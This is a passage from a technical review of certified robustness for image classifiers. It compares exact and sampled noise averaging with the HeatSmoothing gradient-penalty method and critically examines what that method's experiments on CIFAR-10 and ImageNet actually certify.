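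The next table compares the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with those of the best earlier method for ℓ1, which adds uniform noise independently to each pixel and samples it 100,000 times. The number of passes is 2λ × 255, rounded down, at the noise level that gave the result.

| ℓ1 radius | Sampled uniform noise | Splitting noise | Passes with splitting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% | 662 |
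| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% | 1,104 |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% | 2,650 |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% | 2,650 |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% | 3,091 |

At the highest noise level, certifying an image with the exact average took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampling. At moderate noise levels, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the exact average, but at high levels most of it comes from the type of noise. Strong additive noise scatters uninformative pixel values over a wide range, while splitting noise sets them all to 0.5, which a network can more easily learn to ignore.

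Sharing one random number across pixels fails for additive noise. Levine and Feizi give a two-pixel example in which f checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so the average is 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0 at (0.6, 0.4). These points are 0.4 apart in ℓ1 distance, so with independent uniform noise of the same strength (λ = 0.5), the average could have changed by at most 0.4. Gaussian noise has the same problem, since a shared draw moves the image along a single line and does not hide a perturbation in any other direction.

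The ℓ1 certificate also doesn't convert into a useful ℓ2 one. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ1 length up to √3,072 ≈ 55 times its ℓ2 length, so an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.07. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other norms. They mention a deterministic ℓ2 method by Kao et al., but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the dimension. To make it practical, Kao et al. smooth only a low-dimensional space inside the network. They then need another method to bound the Lipschitz constant of the layers before that space.

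### Why deep networks resist

Numerical quadrature is a standard way to compute an integral without random sampling. It evaluates the function at chosen points and takes a weighted average. In one dimension, a few dozen points are often enough. In many dimensions, a grid is impractical, since even two points per coordinate would require about 10^45,000 forward passes for an ImageNet image. Other rules need far fewer points when the function is smooth or depends mainly on a few coordinates, but a class vote jumps between 0 and 1 at a boundary whose shape nobody knows in advance.

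No deterministic choice of points can give a guarantee for every network. Suppose a procedure runs f on a million chosen inputs and gets class A each time. The network f might return A everywhere, or it might return A at those points and B everywhere else. The procedure gets the same outputs in both cases, but in exact arithmetic p_A is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A deterministic method with a guarantee must therefore use the network's weights or some assumption about its structure.

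Even with the weights available, computing p_A exactly is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Take a formula with n true-or-false variables, and an input x with n coordinates, all equal to 0. After the noise is added, each coordinate is independently positive with probability one half, so the signs are n fair random bits. A ReLU network can convert each sign into a 0 or a 1 with a very steep ramp just above zero, then evaluate the formula with sums and thresholds. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a or b" is true when the bits add up to at least 1, and "a and b" is true when they add up to 2. If the network returns class A exactly when the formula is true, p_A is the share of all 2ⁿ assignments that satisfy it.

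For example, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) writes the formula "(a and b) or not c" as a small ReLU network. Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so with random signs as inputs, p_A would be 0.625 and the certified radius 0.32σ. With 100 variables, multiplying the exact value of p_A by 2¹⁰⁰ would give the number of satisfying assignments. The ramp occasionally produces the wrong sign when an input is very close to zero, but a steep enough ramp keeps the total error below half of one assignment's share of the probability, so rounding still gives the right count. For n variables, the required slope can be written in slightly more than n binary digits.

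Counting satisfying assignments is a standard #P-complete problem. An efficient algorithm for it would also count the solutions of every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Several papers prove the same hardness for counting problems about neural networks:

- *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves it for networks whose inputs are all −1 or 1, using one unit for each clause of the formula and one more to combine them.
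- *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) turns a formula into a network that has exactly one rule-breaking input for each satisfying assignment.
- *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that counting remains hard for ReLU networks only three units wide.

These results count inputs in a given set, and the sign construction carries the argument over to Gaussian noise.

Even finding the label of g can be hard, because it depends on whether one class has more than half of the probability. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves that the corresponding majority question is complete for PP, the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all possibilities have some property. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is also PP-complete to decide whether the misclassified share of a ball around an input exceeds a threshold.

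### Estimation within a fixed error

These results concern exact answers. Telling 2ⁿ⁻¹ satisfying assignments from 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 requires an error below 2⁻ⁿ, but a certificate can use an estimate with a fixed error ε, as long as the radius accounts for it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 noisy copies of the input are enough to estimate p_A to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the network or the input's dimension.

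Proving that an efficient deterministic algorithm can estimate p_A to within 0.1 for every network would also prove that P = BPP. This is the statement that every efficient randomized algorithm that answers yes or no, and is wrong at most a third of the time, has an efficient deterministic replacement. The proof uses the sign construction. For a fixed question, one can write the randomized algorithm as a network that uses the signs of the noise as its random bits. A deterministic estimate of p_A to within 0.1 would then reveal the more probable answer, which is the right one. Whether P = BPP is a famous open problem, but most complexity theorists expect it to be true, so a general deterministic estimator may exist.

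A weaker goal is to use randomness only once, before any input arrives. For one fixed network, a large enough random set of noise vectors will be accurate on every possible image. CIFAR-10 allows 256^3,072 possible images, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them together shows that about 85 million vectors give an error below 0.01 on every image and every class, with 99.9% confidence over the single draw. An attacker who knew these vectors could not exploit them, because no image with a larger error would exist. This surrogate would have a uniform error bound, but it would need 85 million forward passes per image instead of one.

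The task is easier if the result only has to be accurate on average. *Constructive derandomization of query algorithms* (2019) studies randomized procedures that read only parts of their input. It finds that, without extra assumptions, a deterministic replacement must either read much more of the input or be accurate only on average over inputs. For neural networks, the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) beats sampling on average over wide networks with random weights, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for any particular trained network.

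### Smoothing computer programs

The same problem arose in research on computer programs years before randomized smoothing. In *Smooth Interpretation*, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2010) wanted to tune the numerical settings of control programs, such as the temperatures at which a thermostat switches a heater on and off. Search methods that move downhill on an error function often get stuck on this task because a program's if-statements create jumps and flat regions. Averaging the program's output over Gaussian noise on its inputs removes the jumps. The researchers rejected sampling because they knew of no way to guarantee that the samples would cover all the runs that affect the average.

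Exact smoothing is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can compute the exact average for every program. *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2011) states this without proof. It holds because a program can ignore its input, simulate another program, and output 1 if that program ever stops. The average is then 1 if the simulated program stops and 0 if it doesn't, and no algorithm can determine which in every case. An ordinary feedforward network has no loops, so its average is computable in principle, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time.

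The 2010 method follows a distribution through the program instead of individual inputs, representing the variables as a weighted mixture of Gaussians. At each if-statement, it computes the probability of each branch and sends a copy of the mixture down both, with adjusted weights. When the mixture has too many components, it merges similar ones. This is fast but can be inaccurate. In one of the paper's own examples, the program keeps x if it is positive and otherwise sets it to 0, as a ReLU does. For an input of 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 1, the method gives 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.345, while the true average is 0.698. The result is too low because the method leaves the mean at 0.5 on the positive branch, although the values that take this branch average about 1.01. This error is avoidable because the average for a single ReLU has an exact formula, but the method has no bound on its error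 for larger programs.

The 2011 method returns an interval that provably contains the true average at every input. It constructs two simpler programs, one whose output is never above the original's and one whose output is never below it. Each is a sum of linear functions, and each function applies only inside a box, which is a range for each variable. The Gaussian average of such a function has a closed form because the noise on each variable is independent, so the integral splits into one-dimensional integrals. Averaging preserves order, so the true average lies between the averages of the two simpler programs.

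An interval of this kind for p_A would support a certificate, since its lower end can be used in the radius formula. However, the method does not limit the interval's width. A ReLU network is also a collection of linear pieces, but the pieces have slanted sides and there can be exponentially many of them. An algorithm that stores a limited number of boxes would have to cover many pieces with each box. For a deep network with thousands of inputs, the resulting interval could run from 0 to 1, which would certify nothing.

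## How can a gradient penalty train a network to equal its own noise average?

No practical formula gives the exact Gaussian average of a general deep network, but a developer can try to train a second network whose ordinary output equals that average. Campbell and colleagues do this with a gradient penalty, a training term that penalizes the squared size of the network's derivative with respect to its input. Both the penalty and averaging over noise make the output change more slowly as the input changes. They base the method on a 1995 result about training on noisy inputs and on the heat equation from physics.

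### Bishop's equivalence

Adding random noise to the training inputs can help a network generalize to new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does to the training loss. Take a network y with one input and one output, a training target t, and the loss ½(y(x) − t)². Add noise η with mean 0 and variance σ² to the input, and expand the output as a Taylor series:

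y(x + η) = y(x) + η y′(x) + ½η² y″(x) + terms in η³ and higher.

Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. The terms in η average to zero and η² averages to σ², which leaves, up to order σ²,

½(y − t)² + ½σ² (y′)² + ½σ² (y − t) y″.

Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of one half, which the expansion does not produce. With many inputs and outputs, the same terms are summed over every input coordinate and output.

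The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a gradient penalty. The third is hard to train with because it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and because it has no lower bound, so a training algorithm could lower the loss forever by making this term more negative. Bishop argues that one can drop it. Without noise, the best possible network returns the mean target at each x, and small noise moves this optimum only by an amount of order σ². At the optimum, y − t therefore averages to order σ², and the third term, which already carries a factor of σ², is of order σ⁴. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) repeats the argument for a network that fits every training target exactly, so that y − t is zero.

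This shows that the third term is tiny at the optimum, but removing it could still move the optimum, because the position of a minimum depends on the slope of the loss, not its value. When y changes a little, (y − t)y″ changes by about y″ times that amount, even where y equals t. The term's slope is therefore of order σ², the same order as the smoothing.

The exact solution confirms that the term matters. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, showed that a network trained on noisy copies of n examples tends towards

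y(x) = Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ) tᵢ / Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ),

where K is the density of the noise. This is a weighted average of the training targets, with the largest weights on the nearest examples. If the examples cover the input space evenly and densely, it becomes the Gaussian average of the target function. For the target cos ωx, it multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), or about 1 − σ²ω²/2 when σω is small. Minimizing the loss with the gradient penalty alone multiplies the wave by 1/(1 + σ²ω²), or about 1 − σ²ω². The penalty therefore smooths like noise of twice the variance, and restoring the third term brings the factor back to 1 − σ²ω²/2.

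Others noticed in the 1990s that the match was imperfect. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) described the penalties that input noise creates as "related to, but distinct from" the usual ones. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) connected Gaussian input noise with the heat equation and found that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on the network's global smoothness.

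### From the heat equation to a training loss

Campbell and colleagues use Bishop's result in the opposite direction. Instead of adding noise to get a smoother network, they add the penalty to get a network that behaves as if someone had averaged it over noise. Their main derivation goes through the heat equation, which describes how a temperature pattern evens out over time:

∂u/∂t = (σ²/2) Δu.

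Here u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, and Δu is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of u with respect to each coordinate of x. The Laplacian is positive where u is lower than its average over nearby points, so cold spots warm up and hot spots cool down. If u starts as the network f at time 0, at time 1 it is exactly the Gaussian average of f at noise level σ. This is because Gaussian noise of variance σ² can be written as the sum of many small independent noises, and averaging over each of them advances u by a small time step.

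To follow the equation on a computer, divide the time from 0 to 1 into n steps of length h = 1/n. In an implicit step, the next function f^(k+1) must satisfy

f^(k+1) − f^(k) = (hσ²/2) Δf^(k+1).

This step uses the Laplacian of the new function, so finding that function requires solving an equation. An explicit step would use the Laplacian of the old function, which can be evaluated directly. A single explicit step is the Taylor formula that gave a probability of −0.56 in the earlier example.

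A training loss can solve this equation without computing any second derivatives. Consider the function v that minimizes

½ ∫ [ (v − f^(k))² + (hσ²/2) ‖∇v‖² ] dx,

where ∇v is the gradient, the list of derivatives of v with respect to each coordinate. At the minimum, changing v by a small bump b must leave the loss unchanged to first order. The bump changes the squared distance in proportion to (v − f^(k))b and the penalty in proportion to (hσ²/2)∇v·∇b. Integration by parts turns the second expression into −(hσ²/2)(Δv)b. The two must cancel for every possible bump, so v − f^(k) = (hσ²/2)Δv at every point, which is the implicit step. (This is an application of the Euler-Lagrange equation from the calculus of variations.)

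The developer trains a new network to stay close to the current one, with a penalty on the new network's gradient. The new network then replaces the current one, and the training repeats. After n rounds, the last network should approximate the Gaussian average of the first.

### A cosine as a test case

The function f(x) = cos ωx shows how accurate the approximation is when every round finds the exact minimum. Averaging over noise keeps the wave's shape and multiplies its height by exp(−σ²ω²/2). An implicit step also keeps the shape, and substituting v = a cos ωx into its equation gives a = 1/(1 + σ²ω²/(2n)), so n steps multiply the height by (1 + σ²ω²/(2n))⁻ⁿ.

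| | σω = 1 | σω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True Gaussian average | 0.607 | 0.011 |
| One step | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| Five steps | 0.621 | 0.040 |

The steps remove less of the wave than the true noise average does, and using more steps narrows the gap. Unlike the Taylor formula, they never overshoot. For the class probability (1 + cos 10x)/2 at x = 0 and σ = 0.25, five steps give 0.54, and the true average is 0.52.

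For a general f, the same formula implies that n exact steps compute an average over Gaussian noise whose variance is random, with mean σ² and standard deviation σ²/√n. With five steps, the standard deviation is about 45% of the mean. This makes little difference for a linear classifier. Where the true probability is 0.990, five steps give 0.987, which would lower the certified radius from 2.33σ to 2.23σ.

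The error can be much larger for other functions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, about 98% of Gaussian noise vectors have a length within 3% of σ√3,072. Suppose that f returns class A exactly when an input's distance from x is in that range. The true average for A at x is then 0.98, but the five-step average is only about 0.1, because the random variance makes most of the noise vectors too long or too short. A trained network is unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that even perfect training can't guarantee a small error for every f.

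### The algorithm

Campbell and colleagues call their method HeatSmoothing. It starts from an accurate network trained in the ordinary way on clean images, and it needs no labels, because the current network's outputs serve as the targets. In each round, v minimizes the average over training images of

½‖v(x) − f^(k)(x)‖² + λ(hσ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

The outputs are now vectors with one entry per class. The multiplier λ strengthens the penalty, which can be far smaller than the distance term early in training.

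The gradient of a vector output is a table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, with a row for each class and a column for each input coordinate. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all its entries. For ImageNet, the table has 1,000 rows and about 150,000 columns. One backward pass, the computation that normally finds gradients for training, gives one row, or one weighted combination of rows, so the full table would take 1,000 backward passes per image. The algorithm estimates the sum from a few random combinations:

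1. Run v and the fixed network f^(k) on a training image and compute half the squared distance between their outputs.
2. Draw a random weight for each of the K classes from a normal distribution with variance 1/K, and combine v's outputs into one number, w·v(x).
3. Use a backward pass to find the direction in which a change to the image increases this number fastest.
4. Move the image a distance of 0.1 in that direction, run v again, and divide the change in w·v by 0.1. The result approximates the length of the gradient of w·v.
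5. Square it, multiply by λhσ²/2, and add it to the loss. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new weights, ten times in all.
6. Average the loss over a batch of images and update the weights of v.

The random combinations work because the weights are independent with mean zero. When the squared length of a combined row is averaged over many draws, the products of different rows cancel, leaving the sum of the rows' squared lengths divided by K. The finite difference in step 4 also saves computation, because the difference between two outputs needs only ordinary backward passes, while training on the exact gradient length would require differentiating a derivative.

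On CIFAR-10, Campbell and colleagues used σ = 0.1, λ = 5 and five rounds of 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The original network took 200 epochs to train, so the smoothing took five times as long. On ImageNet, they set σ = 0.25, λ = 100 and five rounds of 15 epochs. Each round took about two days, and they had to stop early. The squared distance between the long output vectors also grew very large early in training, so they replaced it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With that change, the equation for the implicit step no longer describes the minimum.

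In October 2020, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, cut the ImageNet training to a single epoch. They fine-tune the original network with the loss

½‖softmax(v(x)) − softmax(f(x))‖² + (σ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

The softmax keeps the distance term small, so they no longer use λ. They go from f to v in a single step. They also add Gaussian noise to half of v's training images, but the targets still come from f on the clean images. The short training makes it practical to smooth existing networks, and they applied the method to one that others had already trained against adversarial attacks.

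### Where practice leaves the theory

The heat-equation argument requires a particular loss, inputs spread evenly over the whole space, and exact minimization. The formulas that Campbell and colleagues give depart from these requirements in several ways. The consequences below are derived from those formulas, and neither paper reports measuring them.

#### The amount of smoothing

In the derivation for a single output, the factor ½ multiplies the whole loss, which gives the required term (hσ²/2)Δv. In the loss for vector outputs, ½ multiplies only the squared distance, and the penalty's coefficient is still hσ²/2. Minimizing this loss gives v − f^(k) = hσ²Δv, so each step smooths with twice the intended variance. Bishop's gradient penalty also doubles the variance once the second-derivative term is dropped, so it agrees with the vector loss. The method's two justifications, the heat equation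 and Bishop's penalty, therefore differ by a factor of two, and the heat equation gives the correct variance.

The multiplier λ = 5 raises the variance to ten times the intended value, equivalent to noise of 0.32 instead of 0.1. In the cosine example with σω = 1, five steps should leave 0.621 of the wave. The printed vector loss leaves 0.402, or 0.031 with λ = 5. This multiplier may not have produced the published CIFAR-10 results, because the October paper repeats the same adversarial distances but describes the training without λ.

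Too much smoothing would not by itself make v less safe. A Gaussian average at noise level 0.32 is also the average, at noise level 0.1, of an already smoothed function, so the radius formula with σ = 0.1 would hold for v and would be conservative. But v would no longer approximate the smoothed classifier g at σ = 0.1, so the certificate could not apply to g.

The random projections also change the strength of the penalty. Each projection estimates the squared Jacobian norm divided by K, the number of classes, and the algorithm adds up ten of them without rescaling. The sum is therefore the right size for ten classes but 100 times too small for 1,000. The first ImageNet experiment uses a multiplier of 100, which happens to cancel this error. The October algorithm, as printed, uses the same projections with no multiplier, so its penalty on ImageNet is 1% of the one in the formula.

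Finally, a finite-difference step of 0.1 is coarse when σ is also 0.1. For the cosine, it gives 92% of the true average penalty at σω = 1 but only 44% at σω = 3, so it under-penalizes the network's sharpest features.

#### Probabilities in one term and logits in the other

The October loss measures distance between softmax probabilities but penalizes the gradient of the logits. When the network is confident, the softmax is nearly flat, so large changes to the logits barely alter the probabilities and the distance term does little to offset the penalty. In a two-class network, a small change in the logits increases the distance term in proportion to p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the top class. This increase is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, and the smoothing is correspondingly stronger. Gaussian averaging uses the same σ everywhere, so no single noise level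 matches this loss.

Applying the softmax in both terms would repair the mismatch, with σ²/4 in place of σ²/2 to remove the doubling. The minimizer would then take one implicit step towards the average softmax probability. (The pseudocode in the October paper omits the softmax from the distance. Read literally, it smooths logits in both terms, and an average of logits gives no radius without a further bound.)

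#### The density of the data

Training images do not cover the input space evenly. Let ρ(x) be the probability density of the training data. An average over the data weights both terms of the loss by ρ, and the integration by parts then produces an additional term:

v − f^(k) = (hσ²/2)(Δv + ∇log ρ · ∇v).

The vector ∇log ρ points towards denser data. Campbell and colleagues remove the new term by assuming that ρ is approximately uniform. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, analyzed a case in which only this term remains. An auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so its target function is x itself, whose second derivatives are zero. They prove that with a gradient penalty of strength σ², the best auto-encoder returns x + σ²∇log ρ, up to smaller terms. The network moves every input towards denser data,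 and they use this shift to estimate the shape of the data distribution.

The density term is an error when the goal is a noise average, and it can be large. Suppose the data are normally distributed in some direction with standard deviation 0.05, while σ is 0.25. In the limit of many small steps, v averages f over a spread of only 0.05 in that direction, centered on the mean of the data regardless of x, whereas the Gaussian average would cover a spread of 0.25 centered on x. Alain and Bengio start from manifold learning, which assumes that real data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If images do, they have very many such narrow directions, and an attacker can use them.

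#### A finite training set

In practice, training uses a finite list of images, so the loss has minimizers that do no smoothing. For example, suppose a function v equals f at every training image, is constant in a tiny ball around each one, and takes any values elsewhere. Its distance term and penalty are both zero, so no function has a lower loss. But its value at each training image x is f(x), not the Gaussian average.

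Training with noise has the same weakness. When Koistinen and Holmstrom's formula is evaluated at a training image, another training image 10σ away gets e⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of the image itself. At σ = 0.25, that is a distance of 2.5, equivalent to changing 100 pixels by a quarter of their range. Unless training images lie much closer together than that, the weighted average at each one is effectively its own target.

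An ordinary network cannot easily fit thousands of tiny plateaus, so training will usually produce some smoothing between them. The amount of smoothing depends on the network's design, its starting point and the length of training, none of which the heat equation describes. In Koistinen and Holmstrom's one-dimensional experiment with 40 training points, the weighted-average formula had a mean squared error of 0.0045, and a network trained on noisy copies had an error of 0.0104, although in theory the network tends towards the formula.

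A more basic limitation is that the loss uses f only at the clean training images, even in the October version, which adds noise only to the input of v. If two base networks agree on every training image but differ on noisy copies of them, their Gaussian averages differ, but the loss and its minimizers are the same for both. Information about f between the training images can enter only because v starts as a copy of f. A surrogate trained on sampled averages, such as Park and colleagues', at least uses f's outputs on noisy inputs.

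None of these errors comes with a bound, so a low training loss does not give an ε for the radius formulas, even at a single test image.

### Penalties that still need sampling

Several training methods for randomized smoothing also add a penalty to the loss, but they use it to give the Gaussian average of the base classifier f a larger certified radius. They still estimate that average by Monte Carlo sampling.

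MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, puts the radius itself into the loss. For each training image that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly, it adds

λ · max(target radius − estimated radius, 0).

The term falls to zero once an image's estimated radius reaches the target, so training focuses on images whose radius is still too small. The estimate uses softmax probabilities averaged over several noisy copies of the image. The resulting network is an ordinary base classifier and still has to go through CERTIFY.

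Feng and co-authors (2020) likewise add a term to the training loss that rewards robustness of the smoothed classifier. Jeong and Shin (2020) proposed consistency regularization, which penalizes the network when its predictions on different noisy copies of an image disagree. If these predictions agree more often, p_A rises and the certified radius grows, but each new image still needs 100,000 forward passes.

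## How well did the gradient-penalty models do, and what was certified?

Campbell and colleagues attacked their HeatSmoothing networks and computed certified radii for them. Under attack, the networks were more robust than undefended ones and broadly comparable to randomized smoothing. The certified radii are harder to interpret because the main procedure samples noise around the surrogate v. It therefore certifies a smoothed version of v, rather than v itself or the smoothed classifier g.

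### Attacks on CIFAR-10

In June 2020, Campbell and colleagues trained a 34-layer HeatSmoothing network, ResNet-34, with σ = 0.1. They compared it with three other networks of the same design:

- The undefended network is the original f, which they had trained on clean images.
- The randomized smoothing network learned from images with added noise of σ = 0.1, and it answers by a vote over noisy copies.
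- SmoothAdv, the training method of Salman and colleagues, uses images that an attacker has altered to fool the smoothed classifier. Here the alterations had a length of up to 0.5.

The evaluation used two attacks, each with 20 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest, while keeping the perturbation's length within a fixed limit, here 4.0. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) also adjusts the perturbation's length, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. Against the two sampled classifiers, each step averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image. The table gives the distance at which the attacks succeeded and the L-bound, the radius proportional to the gap between the top two averages.

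| CIFAR-10, median (mean) | L-bound | PGD distance | DDN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeatSmoothing | 0.094 (0.085) | 0.774 (0.902) | 0.536 (0.636) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.090 (0.078) | 0.770 (1.324) | 0.481 (0.621) |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.087 (0.081) | 0.743 (1.268) | 0.455 (0.556) |
| Undefended | – | 0.709 (0.839) | 0.491 (0.571) |

HeatSmoothing has the best value in every column except mean PGD distance, where both sampled classifiers do much better because some of their images took much larger perturbations to misclassify. The other differences are small. HeatSmoothing's median distance is 9% higher than the undefended network's under either attack.

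An attack distance is an upper limit on the safe distance, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. DDN found shorter perturbations than PGD for all four networks, so its figures are closer to the true safe distances. By DDN's figures, randomized smoothing did slightly worse than no defense. At this low noise level, the attack results do not clearly separate the methods.

### Two attempts on ImageNet

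The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 and σ = 0.25. Campbell and colleagues stopped the first run early for lack of time. In October, they reported on the version that retrains f for a single epoch. For comparison, both papers used networks that Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues had trained and released.

An attack on ImageNet counted as a success only when it pushed the correct class out of the network's five highest-scoring classes. This is harder than changing the top class, so the distances are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

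| ImageNet, median (mean) | L-bound | PGD distance | DDN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeatSmoothing, June | 0.076 (0.110) | 2.286 (2.326) | 1.031 (1.210) |
| HeatSmoothing, October | 0.240 (0.190) | 2.759 (2.626) | 1.066 (1.226) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.160 (0.160) | 3.564 (3.024) | 1.154 (1.285) |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.200 (0.180) | 2.679 (2.559) | 1.211 (1.341) |
| Undefended | – | 1.031 (1.283) | 0.857 (0.986) |

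The October network had a larger median L-bound than randomized smoothing, but Campbell and colleagues describe its robustness as comparable to that of the sampled classifiers, not better. Its median robustness under the DDN attack was 24% higher than the undefended network's, compared with 41% higher for randomized smoothing. The result is still useful because the network needed only one epoch of retraining and makes each prediction in a single forward pass.

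The same one-epoch retraining also improved a network that Madry et al. had trained on PGD-attacked images, with perturbations of length up to 3.0. On 1,000 test images, its median certified radius rose from 0.079 to 0.423 and its mean from 0.113 to 0.419. Before retraining, its mean was lower than that of the undefended network, which had a mean of 0.145 and a median of 0. Adversarial training had prepared the network for small, carefully chosen changes, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves an ImageNet image a distance of about 97, more than 30 times as far.

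The largest radius was 0.6158 for all three networks. This equals 2.46σ, the limit for 1,000 noisy copies, reached when all of them agree. The largest radius therefore reflects the sample size, not the networks, and its match with this limit shows that sampling produced these radii.

### The sampled certificate

To certify HeatSmoothing, Campbell and colleagues ran CERTIFY without the small first sample that normally picks the class, and instead used the class that v returns on the clean image. They kept the large sample, with 10,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Skipping the small sample saved little time in their timings on a graphics card.

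| Seconds per image | HeatSmoothing | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classify, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Certify, CIFAR-10 | 0.379 | 0.414 |
| Classify, ImageNet | 0.011 | 0.093 |
| Certify, ImageNet | 2.662 | 2.869 |

Classification was five times faster on CIFAR-10 and eight times faster on ImageNet, but certification was only 7 to 9% faster. On an ordinary processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 13.60 seconds instead of 13.74. These measurements do not support the June paper's claim that the method is "certifiably robust with only a single model query".

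Dropping the first sample is statistically sound. The class v(x) doesn't depend on the noise, so the count from the large sample isn't biased in its favor. But the large sample counts v's predictions on noisy copies of x, so the radius applies to the smoothed version of v, the classifier that returns v's most frequent prediction under noise. A positive radius also shows, up to the usual failure probability, that v and its smoothed version predict the same class at x, but not that v's prediction stays the same when an attacker perturbs x.

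Campbell and colleagues also ran CERTIFY on the undefended network, "for completeness". The radii are valid for g, the smoothed version of f. They do not prove that f is robust when run once on a clean image, and the same reasoning applies to v. A small region where v gives a wrong answer can lie close to x and still contain almost none of the noisy copies.

A system could use the procedure safely by running it on every incoming image and answering only when the radius is positive. If an attacker moves x to a point x′ within the certified radius of x, the smoothed version of v gives the same class at both points. A positive radius at x′ shows that v agrees with the smoothed version there, so the system would return the right class or abstain, again up to the failure probability. But it would need the full set of noisy copies for every image, so it would lose the speed advantage.

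One could try to avoid this by proving that v is always close to its smoothed version. *Randomized Smoothing* (Yu, 2020), a set of lecture notes, shows that a function that changes by at most L per unit of distance differs from its Gaussian average by at most σL√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, keeping this bound below 0.05 would require an L of about 0.009. A network with a proven constant that small would not need smoothing, because an attacker would have to move an image a distance of about 28 to lower the probability of its top class from 0.75 to 0.5.

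### The one-pass certificate

The L-bound needs no sampling, because v's outputs for the clean image give the gap. But its proof assumes that v is exactly the Gaussian average of a function with values between 0 and 1. Neither paper proves that a trained network meets this assumption or bounds how far it deviates from it.

At σ = 0.25, the October median radius of 0.240 corresponds to a gap of 0.77 between the two class probabilities. If the error is at most ε throughout the region, certifying v itself would require subtracting 4ε from this gap. An ε of 0.05 would reduce the radius to 0.177, and an ε of 0.19 would reduce it to zero. An ε of 0.06 would reduce the June median radius of 0.076 to zero.

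For the sampled classifiers, Campbell and colleagues put estimates of the true averages into the same formula. The resulting L-bounds have a small sampling error, but the theorem behind them applies. Because the HeatSmoothing values depend on an untested assumption, comparing 0.240 with 0.200 does not show that HeatSmoothing has the larger guaranteed radius.

The formula also gives larger bounds to overconfident networks. At σ = 0.25, a network that always gives its chosen class a probability of 1 has an L-bound of 0.313 on every image, even if tiny perturbations change its answer. Since smoothing usually makes a network less confident, training that smooths too little may produce a larger L-bound than training that works as intended.

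The attack results are consistent with the CIFAR-10 L-bounds, but they are weak evidence for them. HeatSmoothing's median DDN distance of 0.536 is far above its median L-bound of 0.094. But an L-bound at σ = 0.1 can never exceed 0.125, and the undefended network's median DDN distance was 0.491, so that network would have passed the same comparison without any smoothing. A more informative check would look for images on which an attack changes v's top class within that image's own L-bound. One such image would prove that v is not a Gaussian average at the stated noise level. Neither paper reports this check.

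### Does a larger radius mean a better approximation?

A larger certified radius does not imply that v is closer to the Gaussian average of f. Both papers nevertheless use certified radii to judge this, and Campbell and colleagues write that a "larger radius implies a better approximation". A constant function contains no information about f, but it returns the same class on every noisy copy. It therefore gets the largest radius the sample size allows on every image, which is 0.32 in the CIFAR-10 setup and 0.62 in the ImageNet one.

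A constant function would have a low certified accuracy, since most of its answers would be wrong. But the claim can fail for sensible classifiers too. Take a one-dimensional f that returns class A within a distance σ of the origin and class B elsewhere, and certify the origin:

- If v is simply f, with no smoothing at all, 68% of noisy copies get class A and the radius is 0.48σ.
- If v is the exact Gaussian average of f, its top class is A only within 0.93σ of the origin. Then 65% of noisy copies get class A, and the radius is 0.38σ.

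The perfect approximation has the smaller radius. In other cases smoothing increases the radius, for instance when f has many small, scattered errors that averaging removes. The radius measures how steady v's predictions are under noise, and v can be steady without matching the average of f.

High accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. On ImageNet, f was trained only on clean images, so its smoothed version may make many mistakes, and an exact surrogate would repeat them. If v is more accurate than the smoothed f, the two must differ somewhere, so v may be the better classifier but is not an exact approximation. The natural comparison is between v and the smoothed version of the same f, but the papers mainly compare v with smoothed versions of other networks.

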